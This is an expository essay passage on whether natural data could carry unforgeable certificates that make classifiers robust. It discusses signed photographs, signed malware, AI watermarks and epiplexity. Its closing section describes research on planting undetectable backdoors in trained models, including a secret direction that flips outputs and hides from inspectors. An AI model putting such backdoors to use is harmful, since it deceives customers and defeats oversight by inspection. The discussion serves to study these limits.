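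The tokens are also physically difficult to copy, because the copier would have to place thousands of spheres to within less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Ravinkanth proposes measuring this difficulty as fabrication complexity, using an idealised computer with an added device that builds objects from their descriptions. Unlimited computing power would not help someone who has a perfect description of a token but can't build it. An attacker on an image classifier doesn't have to build anything, because once a camera has turned the speckle into a file, the attacker can easily copy the pattern and paste it beside a different picture.

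Electronic versions of these tokens, which use tiny random differences between circuits, also have a computational weakness. Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues reported in 2010 that machine learning models could predict the responses of several types after training on enough examples. An attacker may therefore be able to imitate a token's behaviour easily even if the token itself is hard to rebuild.

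### Evidence of a long computation

Some objects seem to carry evidence of a long history. A complete table of the best moves in chess would be an example, because it can be defined in a page but would take far longer to compute than anyone can wait. In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett formalized this idea as logical depth. A string has depth greater than t, at significance level s, if every program that prints it within t steps could itself be compressed by more than s bits. Those fast programs are longer than necessary, which suggests that the string came from a shorter, slower one.

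Neither order nor randomness is enough to make an object deep. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses have no short program, but they are shallow too, because a program that contains them runs quickly and can't be compressed. Bennett suggested that living things are deep because of their long evolution, and proved that quick processes are very unlikely to turn shallow objects into deep ones.

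This resembles unforgeability, but an attacker on a classifier starts with a genuine example and makes only a small change. Specifying which ten bits were flipped in a string the size of a CIFAR-10 picture takes about 124 bits. If the original is deep at a significance level of 1,000 bits, the altered string is still deep at about 876 bits. Depth therefore survives small changes, whereas a certificate must become invalid when the content changes.

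No one can check depth efficiently, either. That would require ruling out every fast, incompressible program that outputs the string, and no algorithm can determine in general how far a program can be compressed. Someone who knows how the object arose could repeat the whole computation, but that would take as long as the original did.

### Black holes and efficient observers

One proposal in physics closely resembles a gap between efficient and unbounded attackers. Black holes slowly evaporate by emitting Hawking radiation. In 2012, four physicists pointed out a contradiction in the usual account of a black hole that has already lost more than half of its entropy. Quantum theory seems to require that each newly emitted particle is fully entangled, or correlated in the quantum sense, with the earlier radiation. A smooth horizon requires the same particle to be fully entangled with something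 inside the black hole, but it can't be fully entangled with both. Giving up the entanglement with the inside would put a wall of energy, a "firewall", at the horizon.

One way out is to suppose that the interior is not a separate system but is partly encoded in the earlier radiation. But then someone far away could change the interior instantly by tampering with the radiation. Kim, Tang and Preskill (2020), in *The ghost in the radiation*, argue that such tampering is possible in principle but too complex for any realistic observer. They assume that the radiation is pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient quantum computation can distinguish it from perfectly thermal radiation. "Efficient" here means polynomial in the size of the remaining black hole.

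From this assumption, they prove that the interior behaves like a message in an error-correcting code. Efficient operations on the radiation have at most exponentially small effects on the message, provided the observer's quantum memory is not too large. These operations may be strong and deliberately chosen, unlike the weak random noise that quantum codes usually handle. An observer with unlimited computing power could still damage the message, and if the radiation were not pseudorandom, even an efficient observer might be able to create a firewall.

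Kim and colleagues assume that black holes emit pseudorandom radiation, which they call plausible, "though undeniably speculative". Black holes scramble information thoroughly, and efficient quantum processes can produce pseudorandom states if some one-way functions resist quantum computers. That makes pseudorandom radiation possible, but it doesn't show that black holes emit it.

Even if they do, the radiation couldn't serve as a certificate, because a certificate must be easy to check and the radiation looks thermal to every efficient observer, including one trying to verify it. If an efficient process created the whole state, an observer who also has access to the remaining black hole can efficiently read and change the interior, so the black hole acts as a secret key. Efficient observers without that access can't disturb a message in the interior, but they can't read it either, so a classifier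 outside couldn't use the message to find a label.

### Easy to generate, hard to complete

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that altering part of a picture while keeping the rest consistent, as an attacker might want to do, can be much harder than generating a whole new picture. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If a network of moderate size describes a distribution accurately enough at every noise level, such a model provably produces new samples in polynomial time. People also use these models for posterior sampling, which means drawing a picture from the distribution of pictures that fit some measurements. They do this to fill in missing parts of a picture, sharpen it, or reconstruct a medical scan from incomplete measurements.

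Gupta and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, then for some distributions that a diffusion model describes well, every algorithm for posterior sampling takes more than polynomial time. The obvious method, generating pictures until one fits, takes about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts if a picture must match 100 independent random bits. Under the stronger assumption that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, no algorithm can do much better in general.

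The idea behind the proof is simple. Take a one-way function f, pick a random string s, and output the pair (s, f(s)). Generating pairs is easy, but completing a pair from its second half means inverting f. A network might be unable to describe this distribution at intermediate noise levels, however, so Gupta and colleagues hide the second half more carefully:

1. Each bit of s becomes a number close to R or −R, where R is large enough to keep the two cases apart.
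2. Each bit of f(s) becomes a number from a bell curve restricted to evenly spaced values. For one value of the bit, these are multiples of a small spacing ε. For the other, they are shifted by ε/2.
3. The measurement reveals only the numbers from the second step, with slight noise.

With ε = 0.1, for instance, 0.30 represents one bit value and 0.35 the other. Noise of about 0.005 leaves them distinguishable, while much stronger noise makes both look like an ordinary bell curve. A modest network can therefore describe the data at every noise level. To invert f on a given string, one encodes the string in this way, uses the posterior sampler to fill in the remaining numbers, and rounds them to recover s.

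Construction 7 has the same asymmetry. Generating a signed example is easy, but a forger has to find a signature that is valid for an altered picture under the original verification key. The tampering algorithm of Etesami and colleagues also fails at this step on such data.

The result doesn't show that completion is hard for photographs. Gupta and colleagues build the one-way function into the distribution, just as Garg and colleagues build in signatures, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods give promising results on real pictures. An attacker's task can also be easier than posterior sampling, because the attacker needs only one picture that fools the classifier, while a posterior sampler has to draw from all the pictures that fit the observed data with roughly the right probabilities.

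The pair (s, f(s)) wouldn't work as a certificate anyway. It is bound to s, and anyone can check it without a secret, but an attacker who changes s to s′ can also compute f(s′), which is easy by definition. A one-way function is only hard to invert, and this forgery doesn't require inverting it. Signatures prevent the forgery by requiring a secret that the signer never publishes. A natural process would need an equivalent, some information that shaped both the content and the mark and then disappeared.

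### Hard to predict or hard to forge

Data that nobody can predict may still be easy to forge, meaning that someone who has seen them can easily produce an altered version that passes a check. A list of 1,000 coin tosses is as unpredictable as data can be, but anyone can write down a different list, and no check would show which one came from a coin.

Mains hum is a more practical example. The frequency of an electricity grid drifts unpredictably around 50 or 60 cycles per second, and audio equipment often picks it up. Forensic examiners compare the hum in a recording with a log of the grid's frequency to work out when someone made the recording. Nobody can produce the right hum in advance, but a forger who has the log afterwards can filter out the original hum and add another.

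The physical candidates are each hard in some way, but not in the way a certificate needs:

| Candidate | What is hard | Check without a secret | Bound to the content | Hard to forge for altered content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic dynamics | Forecasting from imprecise measurements | Only with a record of successive states | Partly, through the law of motion | Not in simple cases; otherwise unknown |
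| Disordered material | Building a second copy | No | To the object, but not to a picture of something else | No, once the pattern is a file |
| Logical depth | Producing the object quickly from scratch | No efficient check | No | No |
| Hawking radiation | Detecting or disturbing the interior from outside | No | There is no readable content | Disturbance is hard if the assumption holds, but nothing can be checked |

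Noise makes a certificate in photographs especially difficult. Two pictures of the same scene, taken a moment apart with the same camera, differ slightly in almost every pixel. A natural check has to accept both, so it can't depend on every bit as a signature does. It could still reject changes that camera noise almost never produces, including adversarial ones, since random noise of the same size rarely fools a classifier. But the check would then have to recognise a particular pattern of small changes, and attackers have repeatedly defeated detectors designed to do this.

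## What about data that people sign, mark or encrypt?

People already digitally sign several kinds of data that classifiers sort. Software companies sign programs, which antivirus tools classify as harmful or harmless. Mail servers sign email, which spam filters sort. Some cameras and phones now sign photographs. People added these signatures for reasons unrelated to theorems about robustness, so they show how something like Construction 7 works in practice.

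### How a phone signs a photograph

Most signed photographs follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The image file contains a signed record, called a content credential, of how someone made the picture and edited it. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe how Google's Pixel 10 phones produce this record:

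1. A security chip in the phone generates a signing key and a verification key. The signing key never leaves the chip.
2. The phone sends Google evidence that the key comes from such a chip, and that the phone and its camera app are genuine.
3. Google signs a short statement that vouches for the verification key. Engineers call this statement a certificate, but "key certificate" is clearer here, because it vouches for a key and not for a picture.
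4. The user takes a picture, and the chip signs it along with details of the capture. The phone never uses that key again.
5. Whoever receives the file can check Google's signature on the key certificate, and then the signature on the picture.

An image classifier could run these checks first, label the picture only if both succeed, and otherwise refuse to answer. This would closely resemble Construction 7:

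| Part | Construction 7 | Pixel 10 photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | New for each example, then discarded | New for each picture, and kept inside a chip |
| Verification key | In the example | In the file, inside a key certificate |
| Protection against a swapped key | An error-correcting code | Google's signature |
| What the classifier must know beforehand | Nothing | Google's public key |
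| Who can generate examples | Anyone | Genuine phones |
| Unsigned examples | None | Most photographs |

Both designs use a new key each time. Garg and colleagues did this so that anyone could generate examples. Google did it to protect privacy, because two pictures with the same key would reveal that they came from the same phone.

The error-correcting code in Construction 7 protects the key only if the attacker stays within the budget. With Google's signature, an efficient attacker can rewrite the whole file and still won't have a key that Google has signed. But the classifier has to know Google's public key in advance, as in the first attempt by Garg and colleagues. Their objection to giving the learner extra information is weaker in practice, because Google's public key already exists, while there is no fully robust image classifier to give the learner.

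An unbounded attacker could still forge the signature, but may not need to if the photograph is large. C2PA signatures cover a hash of the picture, a short string that is typically 256 bits long. In an uncompressed photograph of 12 million pixels, there are about 7 × 10⁹² ways to flip twelve bits. Since there are only about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ of the altered pictures should have the same hash as the original. If one in a billion of these fools the classifier, the original signature would still be valid for millions of pictures that fool it, though nobody knows an efficient way to find even one.

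### Valid signatures on malware

A signature shows which key someone used, but not whether the classifier's label is right. The best measurements of this come from Windows programs. To sign a program, a developer proves its identity to a company that issues key certificates, then signs a hash of the program. Windows checks the certificate and the signature, and warns the user if either is missing or invalid.

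Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 3,216,113 signed Windows programs that antivirus tools had flagged as malware or unwanted software, such as adware. About 1.29 million had invalid signatures, which attackers commonly copy from other software. Windows detects that a copied signature is invalid, so in practice the signature is bound to the content, as the second condition on a certificate requires.

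Another 1.91 million programs, however, came with key certificates from publicly trusted issuers, and Windows presents such programs as the work of a verified developer. Most were unwanted software, but 228,206 were malware, about 17 percent of all the malware in the collection.

These attackers signed malware without breaking any cryptography. Some stole signing keys from software companies, and others obtained key certificates in the name of a real or invented firm. Zhao and colleagues could identify the method for only about 26,500 of the 1.91 million programs, and stolen keys accounted for 83 percent of those. *Issued for Abuse* (2018) had measured an underground trade in key certificates. Issuers can revoke a key certificate after discovering abuse, but they had revoked only 17.56 percent of those used to sign malware in the 2026 collection.

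A signature can even make a classifier less robust. In 2017, Kim, Kwon and Dumitras reported in *Certified Malware* that antivirus programs often skip signed files, which helps signed malware escape detection.

Malware detection also differs from the security game, where the attacker has to alter someone else's signed example. Malware authors write their own programs and then get them signed, so they don't need to forge a signature. Signatures do stop them from slipping harmful code into another company's signed program, which is the kind of attack Construction 7 covers.

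### Cameras that sign the wrong picture

Signing devices can fail even when the signature scheme is secure. Nikon released a signing feature for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault on 4 September, according to a company email in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack had used the fault to obtain a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the signing service and decided to revoke every key certificate issued for it.

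Google's phones had a similar problem. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated image with valid credentials from the Pixel camera app. The security chip had kept its signing key secret, but it had signed a picture that did not come from the camera.

Neither case contradicts Theorem 8, because the devices made the signatures and nobody forged one. An attacker who can get a device to sign any picture can have it sign an adversarial example. Construction 7 rules this out because whoever generates an example signs only the original content and then discards the key.

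Even a camera that works correctly will sign a picture of whatever is in front of it. In September 2026, Apple introduced a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the picture data at the sensor. Developers objected that someone could photograph a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* has a depth check that can tell a three-dimensional subject from a flat screen, but an attacker can alter the subject itself. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few stickers on the sign, and a signed photograph of that sign would be genuine.

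### Broken and missing signatures

Ordinary handling breaks signatures too. If a messaging app compresses a photograph or a website resizes it, the signature no longer matches the image, and a classifier like the one in Construction 7 would not classify it.

One solution is for editing software to sign its own output. Google Photos attaches new credentials when someone edits a picture that already has them. Whoever runs the classifier then has to trust the editing software as another signer and decide which edits to accept. Resizing is usually harmless, but an attacker could make an adversarial change in an editor. The credentials would then correctly record that someone had edited the picture, but not that the edit was meant to fool a classifier.

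Email has had this problem for longer. Under the DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) standard, the sender's mail server signs the message, and the receiver looks up the verification key in a public directory. The signer can choose a setting that tolerates changes in spacing, but a mailing list that adds a line at the end still breaks the signature. The standard therefore advises receivers to treat a message with a broken signature like one with no signature. An attacker who alters a signed message loses the benefit of the sender's good reputation, but the filter still has to classify the message. Spammers can also register their own domains and sign their mail correctly.

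Refusing unsigned inputs would exclude a great many photographs. The Japanese company Uravation runs a free tool that checks whether a picture is AI-generated. It analysed 31,734 of the tool's results from 16 September to 1 November 2026. Only 5.8 percent of the images had C2PA data, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026), and 87.3 percent had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. Users chose which pictures to submit, perhaps often because the pictures looked suspicious, so the share among all images online may be quite different.

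Suppose a classifier faced the same mix of images and refused every one without credentials. Each refusal would count as an error. Even if all the credentials were valid and the classifier mislabelled only 2 percent of signed images, its ordinary error rate would be about 94 percent.

If the classifier accepts unsigned images, an attacker can remove the credentials from a signed picture and then change its pixels. The result looks like any other unsigned picture, so the classifier is as easy to fool as it was without signatures. This attack doesn't work on Construction 7, where every genuine example has a signature. Signatures therefore protect a classifier fully only where its operator can require them, as a news agency might for pictures from its own photographers.

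However, support for credentials is spreading, and Google Messages began to display them in 2026. Sood (2026) points out in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that credentials show a file's history, not whether its content is real.

### Watermarks that need a secret key

Companies also watermark the text and images that their AI systems generate, and reading these watermarks usually requires a secret key. Google's SynthID is one widely deployed system. In October 2026, Google made its SynthID Detector generally available, as ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、AIコンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector」一般提供* (2026) reports.

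Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues described the text version of SynthID in 2024. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, according to probabilities that it computes from the text so far. SynthID makes these draws depend on a secret key. A simplified version works as follows:

1. Draw two candidate words from the model.
2. Use the key and the last few words of the text to compute a pseudorandom bit for each candidate.
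3. Keep the candidate with the higher bit. If both bits are equal, choose at random.

Averaged over all possible keys, each word is as likely to appear as before. But if the two candidates always differ, the chosen word has bit 1 about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in other text. In a 200-word passage, the key holder would expect about 150 ones, compared with 100 in unmarked text, where the standard deviation is about 7. When the next word is predictable, the two candidates are often the same, which weakens the watermark. The actual system uses many more candidates and several rounds of comparison.

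Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proved in 2023 that a watermark can be undetectable without the key. They treat the text as a string of bits. The model first writes normally until the text contains enough randomness that it will almost certainly never recur. This opening and the secret key then determine a pseudorandom number u between 0 and 1 for each further bit, and the system writes 1 if u is at most the model's probability for 1. The key holder recomputes each u and gives the bit a score:

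ln(1/u) if the bit is 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) if the bit is 0

The average score per bit is 1 in unmarked text and 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, in marked text wherever the model considered both bits equally likely. Over 1,000 such bits, marked text totals about 1,693 and unmarked text about 1,000, with chance variation of only about 32 in the unmarked total. If one-way functions exist, no efficient observer without the key can tell marked from unmarked text, even after choosing many prompts and reading the answers.

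In 2024, Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song developed an undetectable watermark for images. A diffusion model starts from noise, which is a list of positive and negative numbers. The watermark sets their signs so that they tend to pass secret parity checks, each involving only a few positions. To detect the watermark, the key holder estimates the starting numbers from the picture and counts how many checks hold. If 10 percent of the signs are wrong, a check on three positions still holds about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in an unmarked picture. Degwekar and colleagues used similar sparse checks in their noisy-parity task, but here the checks are hidden in ordinary-looking pictures.

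EU rules require providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, reports that these rules led Anthropic to watermark generated text. As marked output spreads online, it enters the training data of new models, so ordinary training data now contain patterns that only a key holder can read.

But a secret-key watermark isn't a certificate, because a classifier can't check it without the key. Watermarks are also designed to survive compression and light editing, so a small adversarial change usually leaves the mark in place. The mark shows that an AI system generated a picture, but not what the picture depicts.

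A watermark that anyone can check would be closer to a certificate. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues proposed one for text in 2023. The system generates an opening passage, signs it, and hides the signature in the text that follows. For each bit of the signature, it generates short continuations until the hash of one matches the bit, which takes two attempts on average. Anyone with the public key can then read the signature and check it against the opening.

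This partly answers the objection that a certificate is always a separate attachment, because here the signature consists of the choice of words. But a person still had to design it, and it protects only the opening passage. Replacing a 512-bit signature would also require a large change to the text, since about 256 of the short passages would have to be rewritten. An unbounded attacker might need fewer changes if it searched for an altered opening that the old signature still fits.

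### Ciphers that outlasted their first readers

Historical archives contain text whose structure people deliberately hid. In 1809, someone sent one of Napoleon's generals a coded letter about the positions of French and allied troops. No one solved it until 2026, when the engineer Carter Church decrypted it in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, describes dozens of such solutions. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had helped people crack most of them since mid-September.

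These ciphers went unsolved for a long time, but they weren't necessarily hard in the cryptographic sense. Church said that older methods could also have solved many of them, but that historians "have more important problems to solve". The 1809 letter sat ignored in an online archive. Two centuries without a solution are weak evidence of hardness if hardly anyone was looking for one. Similarly, the fact that nobody has yet learned to forge a pattern in photographs is weak evidence that forging it is hard if hardly anyone has tried.

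Some ciphers may instead remain unsolved because the message is too short to determine the key. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with a fixed symbol, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. In 1949, Claude Shannon estimated that around 30 letters of English are enough to determine the right one. With a much shorter message, several keys give sensible text, and even a reader with unlimited computing power can't tell which is correct. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data.

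Ciphers and signatures also protect against different things. A cipher hides a message from anyone without the key, but it doesn't necessarily stop someone from altering the message. A reader who has worked out the key to the 1809 letter could use it to write a new letter in the same code.

### Security that depends on an assumption

Cryptographers have tried much harder to break modern signatures than anyone tried to read the 1809 letter, but the security of these signatures is still an unproved assumption. Such assumptions have failed before. Zhao and colleagues recall that in 2012 the makers of the Flame malware forged a key certificate by exploiting a weakness in MD5, an older hash function, rather than by stealing a signing key.

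In their joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses they had found "have always existed". They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect any signatures on programs, email or photographs. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

If a classifier's robustness depended on a signature scheme whose signatures could be forged efficiently, the classifier would never have been computationally robust. People would have measured a gap between efficient and unbounded attackers only because they did not know the best attack. The classifier might still have been safe in practice until someone discovered that attack.

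Companies can replace a weak signature scheme in new phones and programs, but old photographs would still carry the weak signatures. Once those signatures became easy to forge, anyone could produce a picture that appeared to come from an older camera. A trusted timestamp would help only if its own signature scheme were still secure.

### Do signatures count as natural structure?

Signed photographs are natural data in the sense used so far, because people make and sign them for their own purposes. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS and its partners began building tools for trustworthy photographs and videos about fifteen years ago, in response to claims that real footage from places such as Syria was fake. On this reading, some real data already contain what Construction 7 plants. A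 classifier that required valid signatures could use it to resist efficient attackers who alter a picture after the camera has signed it.

One can also read these cases as showing that people have to add the structure. The phone's security chip supplies a secret that no known natural process provides, and cryptographers designed the signature scheme to make forgery hard. Removing the credentials removes the protection but doesn't change the scene in the picture. This second reading is more relevant to ordinary image classification, because signed photographs give no reason to expect an unforgeable pattern in unsigned ones.

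## Could anyone detect such structure, or show that it is absent?

Suppose the lowest bit of each of 128 particular pixels in every photograph is a fair coin toss, independent of everything else. A camera maker could replace these bits with a 128-bit code that the camera computes from the rest of the picture and a secret key. If one-way functions exist, the maker could choose a keyed function whose codes no efficient observer without the key could tell from coin tosses.

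The same substitution works on any data with enough noise, so efficient tests on samples can't prove that such data contain no hidden structure. An altered version with hidden structure would pass the same tests.

### How much a failed search shows

A failed search is strong evidence that a pattern is absent only if the search would probably have found the pattern if it existed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 percent chance that photographs contain an unforgeable pattern. If a search that would find such a pattern nine times out of ten finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. If the search would find it only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 4.5 percent. If the pattern is pseudorandom, an efficient search would almost certainly miss it, so finding nothing leaves the chance at about 5 percent.

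Checking the camera maker's mark requires a secret key, so the mark is not a certificate. A certificate has a public check, which is an efficient program that detects the structure, so it can stay hidden only while nobody has tried a program that detects it. People have tried very few of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible 10,000-bit programs on photographs. The right one would be easy to recognise, because a wrong program would hardly ever accept all genuine photographs and reject slightly altered copies.

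Compression programs search for structure without knowing what kind to expect, but they can still miss it. A million zeros encrypted with a 128-bit key can be described briefly by giving the cipher, the key and the number of zeros. A compressor that shortened such files without the key would have broken the cipher. Liu and Pass's theorem on shortest programs in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) generalizes this connection. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for compression itself, showing that one-way functions exist exactly when nearly optimal compression is hard on average for some distribution that an efficient program can sample. Neither theorem shows that photographs come from such a distribution.

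### Imitations that pass every test in a class

A theorem from 2009 covers data of any kind, however complicated. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, start by fixing a class of tests, such as all circuits of up to s operations, and a tolerance ε. Let g be any function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1. To describe data, g can be proportional to the probability of each input. The theorem provides another function h that no test f in the class can tell from g:

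| average of f(x) · g(x) − average of f(x) · h(x) | ≤ ε

The complexity of h depends on the tests and on ε, but not on how complicated g is. One of the two proofs builds h by correcting its mistakes, roughly as follows:

1. Start with a constant function h.
2. Look for a test in the class that tells g and h apart by more than ε.
3. If there is one, add or subtract a small multiple of that test to bring h closer to g, and cut off values below 0 or above 1.
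4. Repeat until no test in the class succeeds.

Each correction lowers the average of (g − h)² by at least ε². This average is never more than 1, so the process stops after at most 1/ε² corrections, or 100 if ε is 0.1. The remainder, g − h, contains everything about the data that the tests can't use, whether noise or hidden structure.

For example, suppose each input has 2,000 bits. The first 1,000 are independent and equal 1 with probability 0.6, and a pseudorandom generator produces the other 1,000 from a new hidden seed for each input. An imitation of this data can keep the bias in the first half and fill the second half with independent, uniformly random bits. No efficient test will distinguish the imitation from the original, even though the imitation doesn't use the generator.

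The theorem is harder to apply to pictures. Its version for distributions assumes that no n-bit input has probability above 2^−(n−k), and the size of the imitation grows with 2ᵏ. If a lossless compressor shortens CIFAR-10 pictures from 24,576 to 20,000 bits on average, k is at least 4,576, and the guarantee is useless in practice. A smaller imitation, which doesn't preserve this limit on probabilities, stores a large random sample of real pictures and returns one of them each time. On the order of 10¹¹ pictures would be enough for tests with a million operations and a tolerance of 1 percent. But this imitation copies any certificates along with the pictures, so the existence of a simple imitation doesn't show that the original lacks them.

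Trevisan and colleagues prove that for any size s, there is a function g for which every imitation of size s fails some test only moderately larger than s. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) avoids this limit by letting the size depend on g. It shows that every g with values 0 and 1 has an imitation of some size s that even tests of size s¹⁰⁰ can't distinguish from g by more than 0.1. However, the paper's bound allows s to be as large as n to the power 10³⁰⁰, which no computer could handle.

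Small samples also limit detection. In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, Dwork and Tankala study an unknown rule that labels random n-bit strings 0 or 1. They show that, roughly, an efficient test can recognise a property of the rule from a fixed number of samples only if the property depends on average labels within groups that an efficient program can identify. Such a test can therefore detect from a small sample that strings with many ones usually get label 1, but not an intricate relation that leaves all such averages unchanged.

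### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure how much structure a learner with limited computation can find in data. They consider programs that can both generate data and compute the probability P(x) of any given data x within a time limit T. The best program is the one that minimises this total:

length of the program in bits + average of log₂(1/P(x))

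The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure worth learning within the time limit. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the number of bits still needed to specify the data once the program is known. These bits look random to the learner.

| Source of 1,000 bits | True entropy | Looks random to an efficient learner | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
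| Coin tosses | 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | Very small |
| Pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed | 128 bits | About 1,000 bits | Very small |
| 0101… or 1010…, with equal probability | 1 bit | About 1 bit | Very small |

Finzi and colleagues prove that the figures for the generator hold in general, up to small errors. A learner with unlimited computation could find the seed, but an efficient learner gains nothing by trying to.

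Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate both quantities with neural networks. As a network trains, it uses fewer bits to describe each new symbol. If we plot bits per symbol over the course of training, the simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area between the curve and its final level. Suppose a network uses 8 bits per symbol at first, improves steadily to 3 bits over a million symbols, and then stops improving. The area is ½ × 5 × 1,000,000, or 2.5 million bits. Describing a collection of 10 million symbols with the trained network takes another 30 million bits, so about 92 percent of the 32.5 million total counts as random.

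That estimate relies on a heuristic argument. To get a more rigorous estimate, they train a student network on samples from a teacher network and add up how far the two networks' predictions differ at each step. The sum is approximately the length of a code for rebuilding the student. This method is usually two to ten times slower and gives smaller values, but it tends to rank data sets similarly.

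They used the more rigorous method and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to compare web text, records of chess games and CIFAR-5M, a collection of small images. Epiplexity was a tiny part of the total information in all three. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. The images had the least, although they had the most information overall, and over 99 percent of that information counted as random. A rougher calculation for a trillion symbols and 10²⁵ operations also ranked language first and images last.

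### Why "random" may not mean random

Any structure the networks missed is counted in the random share, so that share sets an upper limit on the amount of hidden structure. But it also includes real noise and patterns that larger networks or longer training would find. A 512-bit signature would take up about 2 percent of a CIFAR-10 picture, so a random share of 99 percent leaves ample room for one but is just as compatible with there being none.

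CIFAR-5M is a good example. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues generated its synthetic pictures in 2020 with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Such models take their noise from a pseudorandom number generator, as Finzi and colleagues point out about synthetic data in general. Anyone could therefore reproduce the millions of pictures exactly from the model, the software and the seeds, which together take up far less space. The networks were not given the seeds and treated nearly everything in the pictures as random.

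Experiments with cellular automata show the same effect on a smaller scale. In the automaton called Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's value if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and the opposite of that value otherwise. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the state of a row of 64 cells 48 steps later. A short program computes this exactly, but the networks made no progress in training. On Rule 15, which produces regular patterns, they quickly learned to predict perfectly.

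They then simplified the task to 32 cells and four steps but hid some of the starting cells, so the network had to predict the final row from the rest. It eventually reached the best possible accuracy, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as one would expect if the network had to consider every possible value of the hidden cells and discard those that did not fit. Ten hidden bits have 1,024 possible values, which is manageable, but 128 hidden bits have about 3 × 10³⁸.

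The usual way of measuring epiplexity would also miss a signature, even one that anyone can check. Suppose each example is a picture followed by a verification key and a signature, and only one signature is valid for each picture and key. A network that predicts the example bit by bit can predict the signature only by forging it. If forging is infeasible, all 512 bits of the signature look random to the network. The definition itself allows a better program, which generates examples by signing pictures with fresh keys and checks the signature when computing an example's probability. The structure would then count as epiplexity, but someone would have to know about the signature scheme to write that program.

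### Hidden structure in models and their output

Researchers have hidden structure in trained models to see whether others could find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a classifier for a customer and secretly keeps a way to change its answers. In one construction, a valid signature triggers the change, as in the earlier backdoor example, and no efficient algorithm without the signing key can find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. But a customer who reads the code might notice that it checks signatures.

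Another construction hides the backdoor even from customers who can inspect everything. It uses a simple network whose first layer multiplies the input by random weights and takes cosines of the results. An honest company draws these weights from a bell curve, while a dishonest one uses the layered data of Bruna and colleagues to fit them to a secret direction. Adding a small multiple of that direction to any input then flips the sign of practically every cosine, which flips the classifier's answer. If the usual lattice assumption holds, no efficient inspector can distinguish the two networks, even with all the weights and training data.

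Goldwasser and colleagues point out that undetectable backdoors limit what anyone can certify by inspection. Even if a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, an undetectable backdoor for that method would yield a classifier that looks the same but has an adversarial example near every input.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) hide a backdoor that even an inspector with unlimited computation can't reliably detect. Their networks begin with a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The backdoor is a list of whole numbers that one can add to any input while barely changing the output. If the matrix compresses the input by a factor of 10,000, an inspector can do only about 1 percent better than guessing, ignoring logarithmic factors.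 An inspector with unlimited computation could find such a list by exhaustive search, but that wouldn't show that someone had planted a backdoor, because networks without a planted backdoor have such lists too.

Honest networks of this type therefore contain pairs of different inputs with nearly the same output, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find these pairs. The random matrix is a common tool for compressing data and wasn't designed for cryptography, so Bogdanov and colleagues find it remarkable that it contains this kind of hardness. This makes it more plausible that a classifier could have hard-to-find errors that nobody planned. But the hardness comes from the matrix rather than the data, and it applies to finding different inputs that the network treats alike. Attackers may still easily find small changes to an input that alter its label.

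Hiding a backdoor also doesn't make other errors hard to find. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, in the 2022 construction with a secret direction, an attacker without the key can efficiently do better than one who uses it.

These backdoors show that careful inspection can miss structure, but they differ from natural certificates. Someone who knows the secret plants a backdoor in the model and gains control over the classifier. A natural certificate would have to be in the data and help a defender who has no secret.

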